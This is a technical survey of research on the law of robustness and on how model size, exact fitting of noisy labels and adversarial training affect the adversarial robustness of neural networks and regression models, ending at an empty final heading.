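Compressing a large network, either by removing most of its weights or by training a small network to copy it, does not avoid the law of robustness. For a network with s non-zero weights out of p, Bubeck and Sellke's bound depends on s, and on p only through a logarithm. The compressed network is therefore about as constrained as one that was small from the start.

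### The MNIST capacity experiment

Bubeck and Sellke test the law using an experiment that Mądry and colleagues ran before the law was proposed. Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny digit classifier that had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image), followed by a layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled the numbers of filters and units and trained each network in three ways: normally, against the one-step attack, and against PGD. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

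The smallest networks gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD, though normal training could make them accurate. Bubeck and Sellke, reading from a chart, estimate that robust accuracy jumped from about 10% (the level of guessing) to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at roughly 3 million.

Mądry and colleagues explain this geometrically. A normal classifier has to separate the training points, whereas a robust one has to separate the boxes around those points, which can require a much more complicated boundary.

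Bubeck and Sellke compare nd with the network sizes at which robustness appeared. Each image has 784 pixels, which would make nd about 47 million, but the pixels of a digit are far from independent. Other researchers put the effective dimension of MNIST at slightly more than 10. Bubeck and Sellke allow for a range of 15 to 150, which puts nd between about 1 million and 10 million. This overlaps with the observed range of 200,000 to 3 million parameters. They use the same reasoning to predict how large a robust ImageNet network would have to be.

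They call the comparison "highly speculative". Nobody knows the right dimension or noise level for MNIST. They assume the noise level equals the error rate of reasonably good models, a couple of per cent. The experiment measured accuracy on attacked test images, while the law concerns training error and slope. The experiment also limited attacks by l∞ distance, while the law uses l2 distance.

The comparison is even weaker evidence than these caveats suggest. Bubeck and Sellke say the law does far better than the classical rule of one parameter per equation, which they take to predict on the order of 10,000 parameters. But a network with ten outputs has ten equations to satisfy per image. The rule of thumb that Belkin and colleagues use, the number of examples times the number of outputs, gives 600,000 parameters, which is within the observed range. The law's prediction spans a factor of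 ten, so it had a good chance of overlapping with the result.

Size also helped somewhat without adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks trained on ordinary images resisted the one-step attack better, especially when the budget was small. *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (Borji, 2022) repeated this test with 26 small convolutional networks of about 10,000 to 1 million parameters, trained normally on MNIST, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. Larger networks generally did better against both the one-step attack and a 20-step PGD attack until the gains leveled off, though some large networks did worse than smaller ones.

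Borji presents this as support for the law, but the results are only loosely related to it. The main chart plots the average of ordinary and robust accuracy, so a network can score higher just by being more accurate on ordinary inputs. Dividing by ordinary accuracy weakened the trend but did not remove it. Training lasted only 10 or 15 passes through the data, and Borji does not report whether any network fitted its training set below the noise level, as the law requires.

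### Weaker assumptions about the data and the weights

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues drop this assumption and require only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. Their bound is of order ε√(n/p), without the factor of √d. In the example with 60,000 inputs in 100 dimensions, this reduces the square root at p = n from 10 to 1. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that about one parameter per example may be enough for a smooth fit. They also mention that models with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

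That suggestion does not follow from the theorem. A bound for all distributions must hold even for the easiest ones, and the stronger bound still applies where isoperimetry holds. Wu and colleagues also say that their result confirms an earlier conjecture about two-layer networks, but the conjecture is stated in terms of neurons, not parameters. A neuron with d inputs has about d parameters, so their bound is weaker than the conjectured one by a factor of √d.

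Their second result limits what any model can do, however large. If n points lie in a bounded region with d dimensions, some of them must be close together, and noise can give close neighbours different labels. They prove that any model fitting below the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order ε × n^(1/d). For 60,000 points, n^(1/d) is only 1.1 when d = 100, but 3 when d = 10 and 9 when d = 5. If the data have few effective dimensions, extra parameters stop helping once the Lipschitz constant has fallen to this bound.

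Peter relaxes four assumptions. If the data form clusters with different values of c, the average value can replace the worst one. The law also extends to models with several outputs, and to sequences in which each input depends on the one before, provided there are enough examples.

In the fourth case, Peter replaces isoperimetry with a condition that lets smooth functions take values far from their average more often. The bound keeps its form but applies only to models with fewer than about 16 parameters per training example, and Peter proves that some such limit is unavoidable. In the 100-dimensional example, a smooth fit requires about 100 parameters per training example. This version therefore shows that models near the interpolation threshold are steep, but not that they stay steep up to nd parameters.

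Another gap was that the result assumed a limit on the size of the weights. In 2021 Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that a two-layer network with m neurons that fits n random labels must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m), however large its weights are. Since such a network has about md parameters, this matches √(nd/p). Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the conjecture, up to a logarithmic factor, for neurons with piecewise linear activation functions, such as the widely used ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

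With unlimited weights, no finite grid can cover the parameter space, so Shmalo covers the space of functions instead. Each ReLU neuron puts a crease in the network's output along a flat surface. Creases on different surfaces cannot cancel, except where the surfaces cross. The slope changes suddenly at a crease, by at most 2K if the function has Lipschitz constant K. Such a function can therefore have huge weights only if they largely cancel, and the same function can be rewritten with weights whose size K limits. Neurons that share a crease count as one, so adding redundant neurons does not weaken the bound.

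The argument relies on creases, so it does not work for smooth neurons, which make none. The conjecture remains largely open for networks of smooth neurons. The argument also cannot extend to all three-layer networks, because the network with the 309-digit number is a counterexample.

### From slopes to decision boundaries

For a classifier, K is hard to interpret without the size of the lead, because doubling every score doubles K without changing any of the answers. Bubeck and Sellke also point out that an exact fit can be almost flat on average, so the law alone does not show that the function is steep near the inputs an attacker would start from.

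von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, address both problems by replacing K with class stability. This is the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier puts in a different class. They assume isoperimetry and a finite family of classifiers, and let p be the logarithm of the number of classifiers in it, which plays the part of the parameter count. Suppose that a classifier's training error is below the lowest error that any member of the family achieves on new data, by some fixed margin. Then, under mild geometric conditions and with p at least n, its class stability is at most of the order √(p/(nd)).

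With 60,000 examples and 100 dimensions, the limit is about 0.1 at p = n, 0.32 at p = 10n and 1 at p = nd, again ignoring constants. Without the geometric conditions, they prove only a limit of p/(n√d), which reaches 1 at p = 10n. For infinite families, they prove a similar result about the classifier's average lead divided by its Lipschitz constant. Doubling all the scores does not change this ratio.

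This result concerns an average distance, so it is closer to what an attacker faces. But isoperimetry also limits how much a larger classifier can gain. The signed distance to the boundary, positive in one class and negative in the other, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so in 100 dimensions about 98% of its values lie within 0.3 of their average. If each class contains a sizeable share of the inputs, that average is close to zero, and typical inputs lie only about 0.1 from the boundary, however many parameters the classifier has. Larger distances are possible only if the data form separate clusters, each almost entirely in one class.

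von Berg and colleagues tested the relation between size and stability on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, and between 128 and 2,048 units per layer, until they classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. To estimate the distance to the boundary, they attacked each image with a growing budget until the answer changed. On both datasets stability rose with width. So did test accuracy, while standard measures of weight size did not follow it. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 gave the same pattern, as did MNIST networks whose units could only switch on or off.

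The gains in stability levelled off in the widest networks. On CIFAR-10, the eight-layer networks grew from about 1.2 million parameters at width 256 to about 36 million at width 2,048. The theoretical limit on stability rises more than fivefold over that range, so something other than the number of parameters limited the stability of the largest networks. The researchers suggest that stability stops rising as a network approaches the best classifier available to it, because moving the boundary further away would reduce accuracy. The fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, so this would be the best classifier of that type, not the best possible.

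They also varied the inputs directly, using artificial data from a 784-dimensional normal distribution. When the variance was small enough for isoperimetry to hold with a moderate c, stability rose with width and then levelled off. When they increased the variance, stability became irregular and fell in the widest networks. This suggests that the benefit of size depends on the distribution of the inputs, though they caution that confirming it would take more widths and more complex data.

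### What the law leaves open for large models

The law gives the lowest slope that a model of a given size could have. It allows large models to be smooth, but does not show that training finds the smooth ones. Linear regression, for example, gains nothing from size. Each parameter comes with its own input variable, so p equals d and the bound for an exact fit is σ√n at every size. If the labels are pure noise and p is much larger than n, the shortest exact fit has a length of about σ√n, so it meets the bound and gets no smoother as the model grows.

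Other models never reach the robustness that the bound allows. Peter describes a 2023 study in which Bombari and colleagues analysed two simplified types of network. One was the random-feature model, which Belkin and colleagues used for their first double descent curve. By the study's measure of sensitivity, it remained fragile at every size. The other type approximates a wide network by treating its output as linear in its parameters. Some models of this type became robust once p reached about nd.

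A second descent in ordinary test error therefore does not guarantee robustness. Adding parameters improved robustness in one type of model but not in another, so the law should not be taken to mean that adding parameters is enough to make a model robust.

A smooth fit is useful only if the model is also accurate on new inputs. The model made of bumps has a low Lipschitz constant and fits every training label, but a new input on a high-dimensional sphere is nearly always more than 1 away from every training input. The model outputs zero for such inputs, so it doesn't predict their labels.

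More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, try to connect the law to errors on new inputs under attack. They consider an attacker who can move each input by a distance r, and compare the average squared error on attacked test inputs with that on attacked training inputs. If the model's training error without an attack is T, they prove that the difference is at least

σ² − (√T + Kr)²

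Even without an attack, no model can have an expected squared error below σ² on new labels. On the training inputs, an attack can raise each absolute error by at most Kr, so a smooth model that fits the noise still does well there. For an exact fit with σ = 0.36, K = 1 and r = 0.1, the expected squared error under attack is at least 0.13 − 0.01 = 0.12 higher on new data than on the training data. A model's robustness on its training data can therefore be a poor guide to its robustness on new data.

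However, this bound is largest when r is zero, meaning there is no attack. In that case it gives the ordinary gap between test and training error that comes from fitting noise, so it does not show that attacks widen the gap. More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on K. The bound across all smooth functions is again of order n^(1/d), and the bound for functions with low error under attack also depends on the attack's radius. Neither bound depends directly on the number of parameters, and More and colleagues ran no experiments. Their work leaves open whether a larger network has a lower robust error on test data.

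Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law can also be avoided without making the network larger, by stopping training when the error reaches the noise level. The margin ε is then zero, and so is the bound on K. A network with far fewer than nd parameters could then be smooth, as long as it is large enough to represent the true pattern. Stopping early has also helped in practice with adversarial training.

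## The view that fitting noisy data exactly makes a model vulnerable

If a small model can stay smooth by stopping before it fits the noise, the exact fit may matter more than the number of parameters. Even one mislabelled example can make a model that fits its training data exactly vulnerable. Suppose a training photograph of a cat has the label "dog". The model must answer "dog" for that photograph, even if it answers "cat" for all nearby images. Hardly any test image will match the photograph exactly, so ordinary test error need not rise. But if an attacker's perturbation budget is large enough to turn another picture of a cat into that photograph, the model will answer "dog".

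### Wrong labels and the inputs around them

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved conditions under which fitting noisy labels exactly makes a model seriously vulnerable. They assume that small balls cover a share c of the test inputs, that each ball contains only one true class, and that no ball is too rare in the data. Some training labels are wrong at random, so with enough training examples, every ball will probably contain a mislabelled one. An attacker who can move an input across its ball can then make any model that fits the training labels exactly misclassify at least a share c of the test inputs.

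For example, suppose the inputs fall evenly into 100 such balls and 1% of labels are wrong. The chance that a given ball contains no wrong label among m training examples is about exp(−m/10,000). With 92,000 examples, this chance is about 1 in 10,000, so all 100 balls contain a wrong label with probability at least 99%. An attacker can then defeat the model on every test input. The model's ordinary test error may still be zero, because it may be wrong only at about 920 isolated points.

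To test this on real networks, Sanyal and colleagues built a toy problem from one image of a 0 and one of a 1. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise, then flipped some of the labels. With little pixel noise, the copies of each digit were too alike for the network to learn the flipped labels, and it stayed robust. With more pixel noise, the network could tell the copies apart, and once it began to fit the wrong labels, its error under attack rose rapidly while its ordinary test error stayed very low. On the full MNIST set and on CIFAR-10, where they tried three kinds of network, wrong labels also raised error under attack much faster than ordinary test error.

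In the toy problem, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples in the network's last hidden layer, as the argument predicts. There were far fewer adversarial examples after 20 iterations, when the network had learned the correct labels but not the flipped ones, than after 160, when it had fitted both. The network had the same number of parameters at both points.

Adversarial training seems to partly prevent networks from fitting wrong labels. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, a normally trained network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were randomised. About 900 of the 9,000 random labels would have been correct by chance, so the adversarially trained network still fitted roughly 7,000 wrong labels. Adversarially trained networks also tend not to fit unusual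 images with correct labels, because these are hard to tell from mislabelled ones, and this lowers accuracy on unperturbed images.

Sanyal and colleagues report that networks are much more vulnerable than memorising wrong labels alone would make them, and that removing those labels does not make a network robust.

### The cost of an exact fit

When labels are numbers instead of classes, almost every label contains some noise, so almost every training point is a potential target. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) calculated how much fitting such labels exactly harms robustness. They take n training inputs spread over a d-dimensional unit cube, with labels equal to a true function plus noise of variance σ². The parameter β measures the function's smoothness, where β = 1 means that its slope is limited and larger values mean that it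 is smoother. The attacker moves each test input by up to ε, and the adversarial risk is the expected squared difference between the prediction at the moved input and the true value at the original input.

For β of at least 1, the best adversarial risk that any method can guarantee is of order

ε² + n^(−2β/(2β+d))

The ε² term arises because the attacker can move an input to a place where the true function has a different value. The other term is the ordinary error of estimating a function from n noisy examples.

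Peng and Yang then consider only δ-interpolating estimators, whose prediction at every training point is within δ of the label. (Here δ is a tolerance, not a perturbation.) With δ = 0 the fit is exact. Every such estimator must pay an extra term:

average over test inputs x of the expected largest (|noise| − δ)² among the training points within ε of x

Noise smaller than δ contributes zero to the term, as does an x with no training point within the attacker's reach. The case where the true function is zero everywhere shows why the term is unavoidable. Each label is then pure noise, so the prediction at a training point must be at least |noise| − δ in size, and the attacker can move the test input to the noisiest training point within reach.

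A model can fit the data this closely without a larger penalty. One can take the best smooth estimator and change its predictions only at the training points, just enough to bring them within δ of their labels. Ordinary test error stays the same because new inputs almost never fall exactly on those points, and error under attack rises by at most a constant multiple of the extra term.

This result does not depend on the number of parameters. The same lower bound applies to a polynomial with n coefficients and a network with a billion parameters if both fit the data exactly. Adding parameters can create the problem by taking a model past the interpolation threshold, but beyond that point neither adding more parameters nor changing the architecture can remove the extra term.

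A nearly exact fit does not lower the risk much. If the tolerance δ is a fixed multiple of σ, the risk has the same order as for an exact fit. The harm from fitting noise disappears once δ is a large enough multiple of √(log n), roughly the rate at which the largest noise among n labels grows, because the model then has to fit hardly any noise.

A two-dimensional example shows how much an exact fit to noisy data can increase the risk under attack. If 10,000 training points are spread evenly over a unit square and an attacker can move inputs by up to 0.01, the attacker can reach a circle with an area of about 0.000314 around each input. That circle contains 3.1 training points on average, and 96% of test inputs have at least one within reach. With normally distributed noise, an exact fit adds about 2σ² to the risk. If σ = 1 and β = 2, this is about 2, while the best achievable risk is about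 0.002, ignoring constants. The danger is smaller for a classifier, because only wrong labels matter. If 1% of the labels are wrong, about 3% of test inputs have a wrongly labeled point within reach.

### More data can make an exact fit worse

With a million training points in the same square, about 314 lie within reach of each test input, and the largest squared noise among them averages nearly 10σ². Once enough points are within reach, the risk of an exact fit grows as log(nε^d), which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size". A method that smooths over the noise does not get worse with more data. Because the true function is bounded, even a model that predicts zero everywhere does better than the exact fit once there is enough data.

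Their simulations used curves on the interval from −2 to 2, with noise of variance 0.5. They compared local polynomial regression, which smooths over the noise, with a version that weights very close training points so heavily that it passes through every label. For one curve and 80 training points, the median squared errors without an attack were similar, at 0.072 for the smooth fit and 0.093 for the exact one. When the attacker could move inputs by 0.05, the errors rose to 0.158 and 0.827 respectively.

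For another curve and an attack of size 0.1, increasing the number of training points from 80 to 300 cut the smooth method's error from 0.19 to 0.12 but raised the exact fit's error from 1.23 to 2.25. The extra term predicts the exact fit's errors almost exactly. On average, about 4 training points lie within reach of a test input when there are 80 in total, and about 15 when there are 300. The largest squared noise among those points averages about 1.2 with 80 training points and 2.2 with 300. Nearly all of the exact fit's error under attack therefore comes from noise it has fitted.

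Peng and Yang also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower. It had about 166,000 parameters and 300 training examples. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the data, its training error kept falling while its ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Its error under an attack of size 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04, although the second figure is imprecise (standard error 1.21). Error under attack was lowest after 20 passes, and ordinary test error was lowest after 30. When the network was given all seven inputs, long training raised the error under attack by less. The theory predicts that extra dimensions will help, but the added inputs also carried useful information, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of dimension.

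### From two dimensions to images

In ten dimensions, with the same 10,000 points, a ball of radius 0.01 has a volume of about 2.6 × 10⁻²⁰, so the chance that it contains any training point is about 3 in 10¹⁶. To have three points within reach on average, the attacker would need a budget of at least 0.4, or 40% of the cube's width. A model could fit each noisy label with a spike so narrow that almost no attack would reach it.

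A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, but photographs fill very little of that space. Their vulnerability to this kind of attack depends on their effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. If it were 2, the calculation for the square would apply. If it is slightly more than 10, the earlier estimate for MNIST, wrong labels would still be hard to reach. With 60,000 points spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube, the budget must be about 0.3 before even one point lies within reach on average. Real images cluster, so some have much closer neighbours, but the elementary argument alone does not show that most images are vulnerable to small attacks.

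Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, confirm this with a more general theorem, which drops the assumption about single-class balls and applies to any bounded set of inputs. Given enough training data with random wrong labels, any model that fits the data exactly can be fooled by an attacker on at least a quarter of inputs. But the amount of data required grows with the number of small balls needed to cover the inputs, which is exponential in the dimension. For MNIST and a pixel budget of 0.2, that number has hundreds of digits. No general theorem can require much less data, because some classifiers on a high-dimensional sphere fit exponentially many noisy labels and are almost perfectly robust.

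Trained networks are nevertheless far more fragile than this. In one of the CIFAR-10 experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, an attack of size 0.001 caused 80% error when about 70% of the labels were wrong, and an attack of size 0.004 caused the same error when about 10% were wrong. If attackers had to reach the mislabelled points, quadrupling the attack size would multiply the number within reach by 4^k, where k is the effective dimension of the data. The larger attack caused the same error with a seventh as many wrong labels, so 4^k should be about 7, which makes k about 1.4. Photographs surely vary in more ways than that, so each wrong label must cause errors well beyond its own point.

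Paleka and Sanyal illustrate how this could happen with data that lie along a line in a plane. A classifier could fit a wrong label by changing its answer on a tiny stretch of the line. It could also fit the label with a T-shaped region of wrong answers, whose narrow stem touches the line at the mislabelled point and whose wide head extends over the neighbouring points. Ordinary test inputs stay on the line, so the head causes no errors on them, but an attacker can push many of them into it. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that networks do something similar in directions in which real images hardly vary. This example doesn't prove that they do, but it would explain why fitting wrong labels makes networks vulnerable even in thousands of dimensions.

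Tests with randomly flipped labels probably also exaggerate the harm done by wrong labels in ordinary datasets. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet34 networks to fit CIFAR-10 exactly, using human annotators' labels, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as robust as those trained on the original labels, while random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few similar images for an attacker to start from.

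### How a benign fit hides large weights

Linear regression gives the clearest example of a model that does well on ordinary inputs and badly under attack. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) study the exact fit with the smallest norm, under conditions that make overfitting benign. As the number of examples grows, the model's error on ordinary inputs approaches the lowest possible, but its adversarial risk grows without limit for attacks of any fixed l2 size. The only further requirement is that the noise does not become too small.

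The earlier example of benign overfitting had 100 training examples, five directions of variance 1 and 10,000 weak ones of variance 0.0001, which absorb the noise:

1. The variances of the weak directions add up to 1, so the part of each training input that lies in them has a length of about 1. These parts are also nearly perpendicular to each other.
2. Fitting noise of size e in one label therefore takes a weight vector of length e. For all 100 labels, the squared lengths add up to about 100σ², so the combined vector is about 10σ long.
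3. On a new input, these weights add only 0.0001 × 100σ², or 0.01σ², to the expected squared error.
4. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can push the input straight along the weight vector. This shifts the prediction by 0.1 × 10σ = σ, which adds about σ² to the squared error, or a hundred times as much.

The push is about 4% of the length of a typical input. In general, the squared length of the weights is at least of order nσ² divided by the total variance of the weak directions. Benign overfitting requires this total variance to be small compared with n, which also makes the weights long.

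Hao and Zhang present this as disproving the conjecture that overparameterisation and benign overfitting together make a model robust. But it does not contradict the law of robustness, whose bound for an exact linear fit is of order 10σ in this example.

A ridge penalty shrinks the weights, but Hao and Zhang prove that, under further conditions, no choice of penalty both keeps adversarial risk bounded and lets ordinary error shrink as fast as it does for the exact fit. The ordinary error of a penalised model may still shrink to zero, but more slowly. If the variances or the true weights fall off quickly, a model that uses only the strongest few directions can avoid this trade-off and do well on both measures.

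Fitting noisy labels can do less harm in classification, because a linear classifier fits a label as soon as its score has the right sign. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy data and still have near-optimal adversarial risk if the perturbations are moderate. Hao and Zhang consider this result consistent with their own because it applies when label noise is low.

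### One network, stopped early or trained to the end

Hao and Zhang extend their theorem to wide two-layer networks. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) say in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* that the assumptions behind this extension effectively turn the network into a linear model, and they study deeper networks in the kernel regime without those assumptions.

A very wide network can fit its data by changing each parameter only slightly, so its output remains almost linear in the parameters throughout training. The neural tangent kernel, a fixed function of two inputs, then determines how much training on one input changes the prediction at the other. It is large when changing the same parameters would affect both predictions in the same way.

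Such a network quickly learns broad patterns that many examples share and slowly fits jagged ones, which include much of the noise in individual labels. Stopping training early therefore works like a penalty on roughness. If training continues forever, the network approaches the minimum-norm interpolant, the smoothest exact fit by the kernel's measure of smoothness.

Hou and colleagues prove that the network reaches the best possible rate of adversarial risk if training stops at the right time. When the true function is smooth enough, this rate has the same form as Peng and Yang's, with an ε² term for the attack and a second term that shrinks as data accumulate. The minimum-norm interpolant does not reach this rate, and its adversarial risk grows at least as fast as log(nε^d) if the number of training points within the attacker's reach keeps growing. Both results are for the same network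 with the same number of parameters, trained for different lengths of time.

A model that fits noisy data exactly can have low ordinary error and still be vulnerable to adversarial attack. In 2023 Haas and colleagues added a very narrow spike to the kernel, so that the model fits each noisy label with a sharp peak and stays smooth elsewhere. As more data are added, its ordinary error approaches the lowest possible, but Hou and colleagues prove that its adversarial risk grows without limit.

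The proofs leave a wide gap between the recommended training time and the times shown to be harmful. With one-dimensional inputs, 100 examples and a true function whose smoothness matches the kernel's, the recommended time is about 22 units, while the proof of harm applies only from 10¹⁴ units. Experiments show that the damage starts much sooner. Error under attack fell and then rose during training with one input, five inputs, and ten medical measurements used to predict diabetes progression. The rise was steep with one input but levelled off in higher dimensions.

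Hou and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with 100,000 hidden units on ten noisy points. The network followed the true curve smoothly when training was stopped early, but had sharp peaks at the noisy points when trained to the end. The theory covers only networks whose kernel stays fixed during training, whereas practical networks learn new features, which changes the kernel.

### Harm without noise

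This might suggest that noise alone makes the model vulnerable, as Hao and Zhang argue. Without noise, the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly is the projection of the true weight vector onto the span of the training inputs. A projection is never longer than the original vector, so the weights cannot become arbitrarily large.

But weights of a reasonable length can still point in the wrong direction. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) study linear regression with perfectly accurate labels and more input features than training examples. They let the attacker move an input only in directions perpendicular to the true weight vector, so the right answer never changes. Any part of the fitted weights perpendicular to the true vector doesn't help predict that answer, but it lets the attacker change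 the model's prediction.

Suppose there are twice as many input variables as training examples, and the true vector has length 1. The exact fit recovers half of the true vector and adds a perpendicular part of length 0.5. The missing half and the perpendicular part each contribute 0.25 to the ordinary squared error, for a total of 0.5. An attacker with ε = 0.4 raises the error to 0.77 by exploiting the perpendicular part.

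A ridge penalty shrinks the perpendicular part but also loses more of the true signal. Ordinary error gives the two equal weight, and the lost signal outweighs the benefit of shrinking the perpendicular part, so the best penalty is zero. Error under attack gives the perpendicular part more weight, so some penalty is worthwhile. In this example, a penalty of 0.2 raises the ordinary error to 0.52 and lowers the error under attack to 0.75. The gain is small here, but with eight times as many inputs as examples, the exact fit has an error of 1.09 under attack, worse than the 1.00 of a model that always predicts zero. An exact fit does less harm when the data are clean, but noise can make adversarial risk grow without limit.

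Donhauser and colleagues found a similar effect in linear classifiers trained adversarially on correct labels. Once a classifier classified every attacked training example correctly, further training made it worse on new data, both with and without an attack. The researchers suggest that continued training increases the classifier's margin on the hardest examples, which forces it to spread its weights over many irrelevant inputs. An l∞ attacker can change all of those inputs at once. Simulations support this explanation. Flipping some of the training labels even made unpenalised classifiers more robust, because they could no longer fit every example, although a well-chosen penalty worked better.

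Small neural networks behaved in much the same way. Donhauser and colleagues trained them to tell 1s from 3s in a version of MNIST with doubtful images removed, and the networks they stopped training early were more robust than those they trained to the end. Large image networks show a similar decline in robustness during adversarial training, which researchers call robust overfitting.

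## The view that extra parameters can make adversarial training less effective

Adversarial training penalises steepness directly, but the network can still overfit, because it learns from a limited number of examples and more parameters give it more ways to fit their peculiarities. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, calculated how this overfitting depends on size in a simple network. In many of the settings they studied, adding parameters beyond a certain point made the adversarially trained network worse under attack. The *Annals of Statistics* published their analysis in 2024.

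### A network with a random first layer

Hassani and Javanmard study the random features model, which Belkin and colleagues used, with wave-shaped features, for their first double descent curve. In this version it is a two-layer network whose first layer stays random. For an input x with d entries, the output is

f(x) = θ₁s(w₁·x) + θ₂s(w₂·x) + … + θ_N s(w_N·x)

Each w is a random direction fixed before training. The function s is a ReLU shifted down by about 0.4 so that each feature averages zero. Training adjusts only the N coefficients θ, so N is the model size.

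Unlike linear regression, this model can have more parameters without having a larger input. N can rise from 100 to 10,000 while the d input entries, the rule for the labels and the attacker's options stay the same. Any change in adversarial risk then comes from the extra parameters.

The entries of the input x are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The label is β·x plus normal noise of variance τ², where β is a unit vector. An attacker can move each test input by up to ε in l2 distance. Training minimises the network's worst-case squared error under the same limit, averaged over n examples, with no other penalty.

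Hassani and Javanmard let N, n and d grow together, keeping the ratios N/d and n/d fixed. In this limit, chance differences between training sets average out and the trained network's adversarial risk converges to a single value, for which they found an exact formula. The formula gives the risk under the true worst-case attack, so it cannot overstate robustness as a test with PGD can.

### From the trained network to a formula

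The proof replaces the network, step by step, with simpler problems that have the same adversarial risk in the limit:

1. An attack of size ε changes most neurons' inputs by only about ε/√d, so few neurons switch on or off. Within the attacker's reach the network is nearly linear, and its worst-case error is close to |e| + εS, where e is the error on the original input and S is the slope there.
2. The slope is almost the same at nearly every input, so one number can stand for all of them.
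3. Each feature splits into a linear part, ½w·x, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The remainders affect the risk just as independent random noise of variance 0.09 would. This is known as Gaussian equivalence, and it turns the network into a linear model with noisy inputs.
4. Training becomes a contest between two sides. One chooses the coefficients to lower the loss, and the other chooses a number for each training example to raise it. The training inputs now enter only through a large matrix of random normal numbers. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem allows the researchers to replace that matrix with two random vectors, without changing the outcome in the limit.
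5. What remains is a contest over only five numbers, which a computer can solve quickly.

The adversarial risk then depends on just two properties of the trained network, its slope S and its expected squared error without an attack, M²:

adversarial risk = M² + 2√(2/π) × εMS + ε²S²

This is the average of (|e| + εS)². The factor √(2/π), about 0.8, appears because a normally distributed error with a mean square of M² has an average size of about 0.8M.

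For example, when ε = 0.5, a network with M = 0.5 and S = 1 has an adversarial risk of 0.25 + 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.90. A flatter network with M = 0.6 and S = 0.5 is less accurate on ordinary inputs but has an adversarial risk of 0.66.

Hassani and Javanmard checked whether the limit describes networks of realistic size by training networks with gradient descent, using d = 100, n = 300 and τ² = 0.5. The average results were very close to the predicted curves, both with almost no attack and with attack budgets as large as 2.

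### Where the risk is lowest

When the attack strength is near zero, the formula reproduces ordinary double descent. Risk peaks at N = n, then falls to its lowest value as N grows without limit.

Even a modest attack changes this. When n = 3d and the labels contain no noise, the risk for attack budgets up to 0.5 is lowest at a network size somewhat above N = n and rises for larger networks. With a noise variance of 0.5, the curves look similar for budgets up to 0.05. The noiseless case is more striking because fitting wrong labels cannot be the cause. Donhauser and colleagues had found that an exact fit could do harm without noise in linear models, but in those models the number of parameters was tied to the number of inputs.

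With budgets of 1 or more, adversarial risk rises with network size from the start, peaks above N = n and then falls. It never falls below 1 + τ², the risk of a model that predicts zero for every input. Training could have set every coefficient to zero, so the trained network must do at least as well as that model on the attacked training examples. It does worse on attacked test inputs, so it has overfitted.

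The peak also moves, from N = n with no attack to larger N as the attack budget grows. One likely reason is that an exact fit near N = n needs very large coefficients, which adversarial training penalizes. The network then needs more parameters before the benefit of a close fit outweighs this penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues saw a similar shift when they used data augmentation, which also makes the training data harder to fit.

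More training data does not remove the larger networks' disadvantage. In one set of curves, with a budget of 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 training examples per input dimension, risk rises with N/n over the whole plotted range. In another set, risk is lowest where N is less than n whenever there are at least ten examples per dimension.

The simple target partly explains this. By the formula for M², a network with ten features per input dimension can approximate a linear target with a squared error of about 0.04. If n = 100d, this size is N = n/10. Adding more features beyond that does little except fit the particular training set more closely. Larger networks would gain more if the target were more complicated.

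In all these cases, a larger network with its extra coefficients set to zero computes the same function as a smaller one, so the best available network never gets worse as N grows. Adversarial training on a finite set of examples nevertheless produces a worse network as N grows.

### The same shift in linear regression

Two years earlier, *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) applied the min-max theorem to a linear model with p weights and n training examples. The same risk formula holds for this model, with S equal to the length of the weight vector.

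They found a trade-off between ordinary and adversarial error that remains even with unlimited data. The weights with the lowest adversarial error are the true weights shrunk towards zero, which makes predictions less accurate on ordinary inputs. Adversarial training approaches the best possible trade-off as the number of examples per weight grows. Gradient descent on models with 1,000 weights gave results close to the theory.

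Javanmard and colleagues also plotted error against p/n. For small budgets, the curve showed double descent with a peak near p = n, and the peak moved to larger p/n as the budget increased. The lowest error was always at a smaller p/n than the peak, as it is for this kind of linear regression without adversarial training.

These curves measure error on ordinary inputs, so they support the shift in the peak but do not show that larger models are easier to attack. Adversarial training with a small or moderate budget lowered the ordinary error of models with more weights than examples, probably by shrinking their weights, much as a ridge penalty would. Models with ten examples per weight had little overfitting to prevent, and adversarial training soon raised their ordinary error.

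### Budgets as large as the signal

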